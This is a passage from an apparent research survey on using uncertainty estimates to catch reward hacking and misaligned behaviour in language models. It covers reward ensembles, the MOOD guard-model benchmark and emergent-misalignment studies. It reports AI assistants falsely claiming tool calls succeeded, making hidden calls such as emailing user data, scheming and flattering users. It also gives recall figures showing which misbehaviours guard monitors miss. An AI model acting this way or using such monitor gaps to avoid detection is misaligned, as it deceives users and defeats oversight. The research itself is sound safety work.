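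Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since given this a theoretical basis. They prove that optimizing the mean of n reward models approaches the result of optimizing their expected score, with a difference that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the expected score is correct, a large enough ensemble solves the problem. But suppose every model overrates lists by 1 point and also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 25 models reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.1 but leaves the 1-point error unchanged. The standard deviation between models would be about 0.5 with or without the shared error, so it can't be used to detect that error.

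Ensembles that take less compute may work nearly as well as separate fine-tuning runs if those runs aren't very diverse. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three scoring layers on one shared network led to gold scores similar to those from three separate reward models.

Some newer methods still rely on uncertainty to reveal errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes that some function of uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be. Shared errors violate this assumption. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats overconfident scores and misleading correlations as separate weaknesses of ordinary reward models. This is more realistic, because a reward model can be uncertain about many responses and still confidently score a list higher.

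### Better choices without better error detection

Penalizing uncertainty can improve the chosen responses even if the uncertainty doesn't identify which judgements are wrong. Suppose a reward model gives every unusual response a score of 3 with a standard deviation of 2. Half of these responses have a true quality of 3 and half have −3. An ordinary response has a score and true quality of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Without a penalty, the developer picks an unusual response, whose quality is 0 on average. If the penalty subtracts one standard deviation from each score (k = 1), the ordinary response scores 1.8 and the unusual ones score 1, so the developer picks the ordinary response, whose quality is 2. But the uncertainty is the same for good and bad unusual responses, so its AUROC for telling them apart is 0.5.

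The gains that Coste and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found may have come from avoiding unfamiliar responses, which is useful when the developer has thousands of alternatives. But a monitor checks one response at a time, so it needs a threshold that works across prompts and doesn't flag every unfamiliar response.

*RewardUQ* (2026) comes closer to testing error detection. It gives each response an interval around its score and counts a judgement as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. In the to-do list example, intervals of one standard deviation run from 0.8 to 1.2 for the honest report and from −0.4 to 2.8 for the false claim. These overlap, so the mistaken preference for the false claim is correctly counted as unconfident. The benchmark records how many right and wrong judgements are confident.

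The researchers compared four methods:

- ensembles of small scoring networks on top of a fixed language model;
- ensembles of LoRA adapters;
- Monte Carlo dropout;
- a Laplace approximation for a single linear scoring layer.

The experiments used three preference datasets for training, with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each, and RewardBench, a separate collection of comparisons, for testing. The language models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the experiments with LoRA ensembles and dropout used only models of up to 4 billion.

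The Laplace layer came first in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks when trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained on about 26 million preference comparisons. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

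These rankings don't cleanly measure error detection, because the main score also rewards accuracy. It is

C_right/(w + 0.2(1 − w)) − C_wrong/((1 − w) + 0.2w),

where w is the share of judgements that are right, and C_right and C_wrong are the shares of all judgements that are confident and right, or confident and wrong. A model that is confident in every judgement can't identify any errors, yet it scores 0.62 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.24 if it is right 70% of the time. The better starting models may therefore have ranked higher partly because they made fewer errors. If the weight of 0.2 were zero, both of these models would score 0, which is the right result for a test of error detection.

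RewardBench also contains responses that nobody had optimized against these reward models. The researchers left out RLHF so they could assess the quality of the uncertainty estimates without the complications of further training. Their results therefore neither confirm nor overturn the earlier gains.

Researchers could answer the question with little extra work by using data from the earlier experiments, which include both proxy and gold scores for 12.5 million responses (12,500 for each of 1,000 prompts). For pairs of responses to the same prompt, they could measure how well uncertainty separates the comparisons that the proxy got wrong from those it got right. The uncertainty should be the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores, because taking the difference removes any constant that a proxy adds to both. Repeating this separately for the highest-scoring responses would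 show whether uncertainty still detects errors under optimization.

### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer which objectives could explain a model's behaviour. Several usually can, so they estimate a distribution over objectives and treat a wide distribution as a reason for caution.

The researchers first used a toxicity classifier as the reward to train chat models, with 70 million to about 1 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. For each prompt, they collected one continuation from the model before this training and one from the model after it. They inferred a reward under which the second would usually score higher than the first. This reward is a weighted sum of features from a fixed language model, with a mean-field variational posterior over the weights. They divided the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each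 round as the prior for the next.

Bou and colleagues measured the variance of the inferred reward to find prompts on which it might be unreliable. The variance had a correlation of 0.989 with Mahalanobis distance from the training data, and it rose when they inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts. They conclude that the variance reliably identifies out-of-distribution inputs where people shouldn't trust the inferred reward.

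The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the correlation with distance follows largely from the method. For a weighted sum with independent weights, the variance is

v₁φ₁² + v₂φ₂² + … ,

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the response's features and v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances of their weights. Bou and colleagues rescaled the features so that each averages zero on the training data. If the weight variances are similar, which theory suggests can happen in a mean-field posterior with many weights, the sum mostly measures how far a response lies from the training average. It would increase with distance even if the inferred reward judged every unfamiliar response correctly.

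The keyword test has the same ambiguity. Bou and colleagues expected that adding irrelevant words would make a sound reward less certain and make a reward that had learned the keywords as a shortcut overconfident. But irrelevant words also make a text less familiar, which could also lower certainty. Comparing the result with that of a reward known to have learned the shortcut would show whether the test can distinguish the two kinds of reward.

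The stronger evidence comes from using the inferred reward to train a model with about 1 billion parameters. With the reward from the first round, when uncertainty was highest, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, its text was coherent and toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier. The high uncertainty in the first round would therefore have been a good reason not to use that reward.

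The first round also had only a fifth of the data, so the comparison doesn't show that uncertainty predicts over-optimization better than the number of examples does. Training used the average inferred reward with no uncertainty penalty, so the experiment tested whether an objective was ready to use, not whether its uncertainty could identify bad responses.

Bou and colleagues track readiness with the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which for independent weights is the sum of the logarithms of their variances. This sum fell in every round, but it can keep falling while one weight that the data don't constrain stays as uncertain as it was under the prior. To find such a weight, an auditor would have to check the variance on responses that depend on it, including those that appear only after optimization begins.

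## Tests on safety classifiers and misaligned chat models

Guard models, like reward models, may have to judge text that looks nothing like their training data. Feng and colleagues, whose guard model accepted the false to-do list report, built MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark for this situation. It includes an ensemble of fine-tuned classifiers, so it comes close to testing whether several models can reveal a failure that one model misses.

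### Seven kinds of misbehaviour kept out of training

Companies train commercial guard models on so many kinds of misbehaviour that a truly new kind is hard to find. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They took prompts from a public dataset and had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent. A second model scored the harm in each answer, and the score decided whether the label was "safe" or "unsafe". The test sets cover seven kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers kept out of training:

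- **Jailbreaks** (583 conversations): the user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it, and the assistant complies.
- **Missing tools** (1,458): the assistant invents a function, or claims that a call succeeded after it returned an error.
- **Hidden tool use** (1,488): the assistant makes a call that nobody asked for, such as emailing the user's data to someone, and doesn't mention it.
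- **Insecure code** (1,998): the assistant writes code with a security hole.
- **Scheming** (1,006): the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful aim and a plan to conceal it.
- **Extreme sycophancy** (2,203): the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling** (1,499): the assistant steers the user towards actions that harm the user.

To check that these seven were absent from training, the researchers had a language model search the guard model's training data for each one. It flagged matches in fewer than 3% of conversations for six of them, and in 7.8% for controlling replies. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches to mistakes by the checking model. Controlling replies were also by far the easiest to catch, so they may have been more familiar to the guard model than the rest.

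At a 1% false-alarm rate, each monitor can flag about 22 of the 2,160 safe in-distribution test conversations. The table gives recall at that rate for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model. The last three columns add detectors that measure how unfamiliar a conversation is.

| Unsafe conversations | One guard model | Five guard models | One, with perplexity | One, with Mahalanobis distance | One, with both |
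|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
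| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average without in-distribution | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues include the in-distribution set in their averages, which raises every figure by about seven points. With that set excluded, a single guard model catches less than a third of the unfamiliar misbehaviour.

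The missing-tools row is the relevant one for the to-do list assistant. The guard model flagged 0.6% of false reports of success, a lower rate than for ordinary safe conversations.

### Two ways to measure novelty

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave each token (a word or part of a word). Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict whole safe conversations from the training set, so that its perplexity would be higher on other kinds of conversation.

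Perplexity helps with flattery but not with tool errors because it averages over tokens. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens and −ln p is 2 for each, which gives a perplexity of 7.4. If an error message raises five of those values to 6, the average rises only to 2.1 and the perplexity to 8.2. If flattery raises half of the values to 3, the perplexity rises to 12.2. Per-token plots in the paper show the same contrast, with many surprising tokens in a sycophantic reply and very few in a deceptive tool call.

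Mahalanobis distance works on the guard model's internal representation of a conversation, h, taken from its final layer at the last token. Feng and colleagues calculate the average representation μ and the covariance Σ over safe training conversations. The squared distance is

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to shifts in directions where safe conversations vary little. For example, a shift of 5 units gives a distance of 0.5 in a direction where their standard deviation is 10, but a distance of 5 where it is 1.

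The combined monitor adds λ times the novelty score to the guard model's score. The researchers set λ without using unfamiliar data, choosing the largest value that didn't reduce recall on in-distribution unsafe conversations. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters plus both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a guard model with 32 billion parameters alone.

Feng and colleagues use the to-do list conversation to illustrate a failure that novelty detection catches, but in the 9-billion-parameter test the best combination caught only about 39 of the 1,458 missing-tools conversations. When they plotted a larger guard model's representations, in-distribution conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and the tool and code conversations lay well away from it. The representation therefore contains some signal of novelty, but it is too weak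 to pass a 1% threshold very often. Feature collapse may have removed the rest of the signal.

Examples of a related failure helped much more. When the researchers added the hidden-tool-use conversations to the training data, recall on missing tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. But a guard model trained on the other six kinds of misbehaviour still caught only 1.9% of the insecure code.

### What the ensemble result leaves open

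The five guard models differ only in their fine-tuning runs. Feng and colleagues scored each conversation by the highest "unsafe" score from any of the five, hoping that at least one would react to an unfamiliar danger. Average recall fell slightly with Gemma 2 9B and rose slightly with Qwen2.5 7B, from 32.0% to 33.5%. The researchers found that the five models' outputs were highly correlated, so the ensemble behaved much like a single guard model. Reward ensembles have the same weakness when their members share an error.

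Taking the highest score also increases false alarms, because the ensemble raises one whenever any member does. The threshold therefore has to rise to keep false alarms at 1%. If the members' false alarms were independent, each member could flag only about 0.2% of safe conversations.

More importantly, the highest score doesn't measure disagreement. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and four guard models give a conversation a 0.02 probability of being unsafe while the fifth gives it 0.6. The conversation passes because the highest score is below the threshold. The standard deviation is 0.23, which could be far above its usual value for safe conversations, so a monitor using it might raise an alarm. If all five models give 0.95, the highest score triggers an alarm but the standard deviation is zero. Disagreement would therefore have to supplement the guard model's score, as perplexity and Mahalanobis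 distance do. MOOD doesn't include that combination.

High correlation makes such a score less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. Five models can have highly correlated scores simply because they all separate plainly safe conversations from plainly unsafe ones, and the small remaining differences could still be larger on unfamiliar inputs. The insecure-code result is a worse sign, because none of the five models scored any of the 1,998 conversations above the threshold. Any disagreement was therefore among scores that all counted as safe.

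MOOD also includes no variational or Laplace method. Its Mahalanobis results do hint at how one of them might perform. For an output layer that is a linear regression with an intercept and a very wide prior, the epistemic variance of a prediction is

σ²(1 + d²)/N,

where σ² is the noise variance, N is the number of training examples and d is the Mahalanobis distance from all of them. This variance puts inputs in exactly the same order as d. A Laplace approximation for a classifier's last layer differs somewhat, because it gives less weight to training examples on which the classifier is confident, and Feng and colleagues measured distance from safe conversations only. Still, one would expect last-layer Laplace to share some of the detector's success with jailbreaks, and also its false alarms. This is an inference from the formula, and methods that vary weights throughout the network could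 behave differently.

### The cost of flagging novelty

There can be many such false alarms, as in the Swahili test, but adding twenty examples prevented most of them. Average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. The perplexity combination flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations without the added examples.

A small share of unfamiliar traffic can triple the false-alarm rate. If 2% of harmless conversations come from a group missing from the Mahalanobis detector's training data, and the combination flags 98.4% of them, as it first did with Swahili, the overall rate rises from 1% to about 3%. Reviewers would have to check the extra false alarms until someone noticed the pattern and added examples from that group.

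Uncertainty stated in words depended much less on the language of the conversation. Feng and colleagues prompted a model fine-tuned on general instructions to rate how certain it was that a conversation was aligned. Adding this rating to the Gemma 2 9B guard model raised average recall from 38.8% to 41.2% while flagging only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. But when used on its own, the rating caught nothing with three of the six language models tested.

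### Emergent misalignment

When a chat model fails to generalize, the failure appears in its replies. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on secure code and another on insecure code, then had both complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The copy trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun before shooting.

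As with the to-do list assistant, more than one rule fits the training data. A model fine-tuned only on harmful medical advice could learn "give bad medical advice" or "be harmful", and the two rules lead to different behaviour only on other topics. On those topics, the model keeps the harmlessness from its earlier training only if it learns the narrow rule.

Measuring emergent misalignment requires a control, because harmless fine-tuning also changes behaviour. According to the LessWrong post *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a small Qwen model fine-tuned on several benign datasets counts as misaligned under the usual evaluation. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore count a model as misaligned only if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code did.

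### Uncertainty from one token to the next

*What do Uncertainty Lens tell about Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) is the only study that applies uncertainty measures directly to these models, and the same kind of control changed its conclusion. Misaligned models were significantly more uncertain than the originals, but a model fine-tuned on benign examples was about as uncertain as the misaligned ones. The study therefore attributes the increase to the change of domain, not misalignment. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever average uncertainty rose would also have flagged the benign model.

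The study did find a difference in how uncertainty changes within a reply. At each token, the entropy of the model's prediction shows how many continuations are plausible. Lag-1 autocorrelation measures whether a token with high entropy tends to follow another with high entropy:

r = Σ(Hₜ − H̄)(Hₜ₊₁ − H̄) / Σ(Hₜ − H̄)²,

where Hₜ is the entropy at token t and H̄ is the average over the reply. Take two replies of eight tokens, with entropies of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Both average 0.5, but the autocorrelation is 0.63 for the one whose uncertainty comes in a single stretch and −0.88 for the one that alternates.

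Misaligned models had higher autocorrelation. The study interprets this as uncertainty about whether to behave well or badly, rather than about which of several equivalent words to use. That makes sense, since a choice of wording usually affects only a token or two, while uncertainty about how to behave could affect a whole passage. But a change of subject or an unusual format, for example, could also produce long stretches of high entropy. The benign control makes it less likely that fine-tuning in general explains the result, but it can't rule out an effect specific to the harmful training text.

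To be useful to a monitor, autocorrelation would have to be higher in a model's harmful replies than in its harmless ones, not just different between models. Token entropy also comes from a single set of weights, so even a successful detector of this kind wouldn't show that sampling many sets of weights adds anything.

### Why open-ended replies are hard to score

Most of these models misbehave only some of the time, so there is real uncertainty to detect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. On prompts outside these domains, the resulting models gave misaligned replies 27%, 35% and 27% of the time. But to isolate the epistemic part of the uncertainty, a monitor has to estimate each adapter's rate of misaligned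 replies separately.

Measuring uncertainty on multiple-choice questions takes one pass per adapter, but the possible harmful replies to an open-ended prompt can't all be listed. Suppose an assistant writes ten differently worded replies after a failed tool call, and seven claim success while three report the error. Treating each wording as a separate outcome gives an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A monitor should instead group the replies by what they claim, which gives 0.61 nats.

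Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of answers that have the same meaning. *DEEPO* (2026), which describes a training method for models that answer questions about images, measures it alongside the average entropy of the answer tokens. The two measures rise and fall together across questions, but the paper doesn't treat either as a replacement for the other. It can compute both because each question has a short answer to extract. A chat reply has no short answer to extract, and the harmful part might be one sentence in the middle or something left out.

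Training can also affect the two measures differently. In Liu's experiments, a final stage of training on human preferences reduced average token entropy by only 34%, so much of the uncertainty about wording remained even in models that often gave the same answer every time.

Researchers usually use another language model to judge which replies are misaligned, but these judges disagree. When two judges scored the same 100 completions for Schreiber and Goldstein, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.60. Judging errors hide some of the disagreement between adapters. In the earlier example, where three adapters refuse a harmful request 95% of the time and two refuse it 5% of the time, epistemic uncertainty was 0.48 nats. If a judge mislabels one reply in ten at random, the measured refusal rates become 86% and 14%, and epistemic uncertainty drops to 0.28 nats.

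Sampling ten replies from each of five adapters also means generating and judging 50 texts for one prompt. Even then, if every adapter misbehaved 27% of the time, chance alone would give their measured rates a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

Haseeb and Tahir use a measure that avoids most of this. For each prompt, they prepare one aligned and one misaligned reply, then calculate how much more likely the misaligned one is under the model, per token. Every sampled adapter could score the same pair in two passes, without a judge. But someone has to write the misaligned reply in advance, and Haseeb and Tahir caution that the score doesn't directly estimate how often a model misbehaves when it writes freely.

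None of these measures can detect a model that is consistently wrong. For factual questions, *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that neither low token entropy nor agreement between repeated answers shows that an answer is true.

### Do separate training runs learn the same misalignment?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from comparing models trained on different datasets, which should differ more than models trained on the same data with different random seeds.

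Haseeb and Tahir looked for the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that did most to push each model's internal state in a misaligned direction. Three of the 368 candidate heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing a model's top five heads with the original versions cut misaligned replies from 39% to 23% in the medical-advice model, from 51% to 13% in the finance model and from 42% to 11% in the sports model. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable, as those taken from one model recovered 59% to 119% of the effect of another model's own heads.

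The fine-tuned models' scores on fixed pairs of replies are closer to what an ensemble would measure. Fine-tuning raised the relative likelihood of the misaligned reply by an average of 0.290 per token with medical data, 0.296 with financial data and 0.290 with sports data. These averages come from only ten prompts, and the medical model wrote all the replies, which could make the models look more alike than they are. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports a similar convergence in the weights, with high cosine similarity between the changes that different harmful tasks produce.

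Changing the course of training doesn't seem to help either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised the learning rate, which can move the weights from one solution to another. The researchers looked for a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but was clearly better aligned on other topics. They found no meaningful difference of this kind, and the apparent differences shrank as they tested on more samples.

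Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found a narrow solution by adding a KL penalty during training. But the broadly misaligned solution had a lower training loss and was more robust to changes in the weights. If the broad solution's loss is lower by 0.01 nats per example, 1,000 examples multiply its posterior odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Robustness gives it a further advantage in variational training, which averages the loss over noisy weights. So even an accurate posterior might give the narrow solution too little probability to appear among ten samples. This is an inference, since Soligo and colleagues compared individual solutions and did not sample from a posterior.

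However, convergence depends on the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted a "misalignment direction" from the internal states of models trained on different data. The directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Similar results across three sets of harmful advice may therefore not extend to every kind of data.

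The random seed also sometimes affects whether a model becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. Two became significantly misaligned with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither. For the three mixed cases, an ensemble might have contained both aligned and misaligned members. But some of the apparent disagreement between seeds may be measurement noise, because a difference can be large without being significant. Llama-3.1-70B scored 2.06 points worse than its control with one seed and 0.99 points worse with the other. The 0.99-point difference was not significant, while Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with a difference of 1.02.

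Training time is the clearest source of variety among the models in these experiments. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, and significant misalignment appeared only after that. The seven runs that became misaligned had also learned, on average, 93% of the task by their last safe checkpoint. An ensemble of checkpoints from throughout training could therefore include both aligned and misaligned models of similar skill, whereas several runs trained to the end might all be misaligned. Keeping only the last few checkpoints, as is usual, would lose this advantage for DeepSeek-V3.1. No one seems to have measured whether disagreement between such checkpoints identifies harmful replies.

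### Misalignment close to the training data

Emergent misalignment is also a problem for any score that rises with novelty. Li, Dai and colleagues measured how far 822 prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's representations, then scored how malicious the fine-tuned model's replies were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and maliciousness was −0.73, so replies tended to be more malicious when prompts were closer to the training data. For the original models, the correlation was −0.07.

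We would expect this if the adapter has less influence on prompts farther from the harmful examples, leaving the original model's good behaviour mostly intact there. A detector based on distance would then give its lowest warning scores to the prompts that produce the most harmful replies, and its AUROC could fall below 0.5. A Bayesian method whose variance grows with distance could fail in the same way, although no one has tested this on these models.

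The correlation overstates how predictable individual replies are, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result. For the three advice datasets, open-endedness may also explain part of the correlation, since open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data and leave more room for a harmful answer. Open-ended prompts didn't tend to lie closer for insecure code, but the correlation still appeared.

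The to-do list assistant fails for the opposite reason, on an input that its training transcripts didn't cover. An uncertainty estimate that rises on unfamiliar inputs might catch that failure, but it is much less likely to catch a harmful habit that is strongest on inputs similar to the training data that produced it.

### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

Another approach is to predict failures before fine-tuning begins. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a forecaster reads a dataset and estimates the probability that training a given model on it will increase a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy. The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. To find the right answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of failure.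 An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the change from benign fine-tuning of the same model.

Leading language models were poor at this when prompted directly, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance. Chen and colleagues did better with a simple formula, a logistic regression on four numbers:

- how often this kind of failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs;
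- how consistently the data push towards it, according to a language model that inspects the dataset;
- the highest such score for any kind of failure, as a measure of how broadly the data may corrupt the model;
- how often the model already chooses the misaligned answer before training.

The formula reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134 on 426 cases with new datasets and stronger models than those used to fit it. The failure increased in about 22% of these cases, so always forecasting 22% would have given a Brier score of 0.17.

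This AUROC isn't comparable with those for uncertainty scores, because it measures how well the forecaster ranks combinations of model, dataset and failure, whereas a monitor ranks individual replies. Its labels also come from multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the forecaster's signals to remove examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice test, but an audit of their conversations showed little advantage.

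Forecasting and weight uncertainty would probably catch different failures. The forecaster looks for harmful patterns in the data, so it suits emergent misalignment, where the sampled models may all agree and so show little uncertainty. The to-do list transcripts contain nothing harmful but are dangerous because of what they leave out, so a forecaster would probably rate them as safe unless someone asked it which situations were missing.

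### Bayesian fine-tuning has not met a misaligned chat model

No published experiment appears to have applied variational or Laplace fine-tuning to a chat model and measured whether disagreement between sampled adapters identifies misaligned replies. The closest results come from Yang and colleagues, whose Laplace reward model helped to choose responses, and Cordero-Encinar and colleagues, whose specialist adapters mostly failed together on malicious prompts.

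One reason may be that the two subjects have developed separately. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* covers Bayesian adapters and safety fine-tuning under different headings, and its examples of where uncertainty matters are medical diagnosis and legal reasoning. Lin and colleagues also describe the safety benefits of Bayesian-LoRA as reliability in medicine and autonomous systems. Both papers address missing knowledge rather than misgeneralized behaviour.

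MOOD would be the easiest place to start because a guard model has only two outputs, which suits Laplace-LoRA, and no one has to judge or group written replies. Researchers could train BLoB and Laplace-LoRA guard models on the same restricted data and add their epistemic uncertainty to the guard score with the same weighted sum. Testing on the missing-tools conversations would show whether this improves on the 2.7% recall of Mahalanobis distance, and testing on the Swahili conversations would show how many false alarms it raises.
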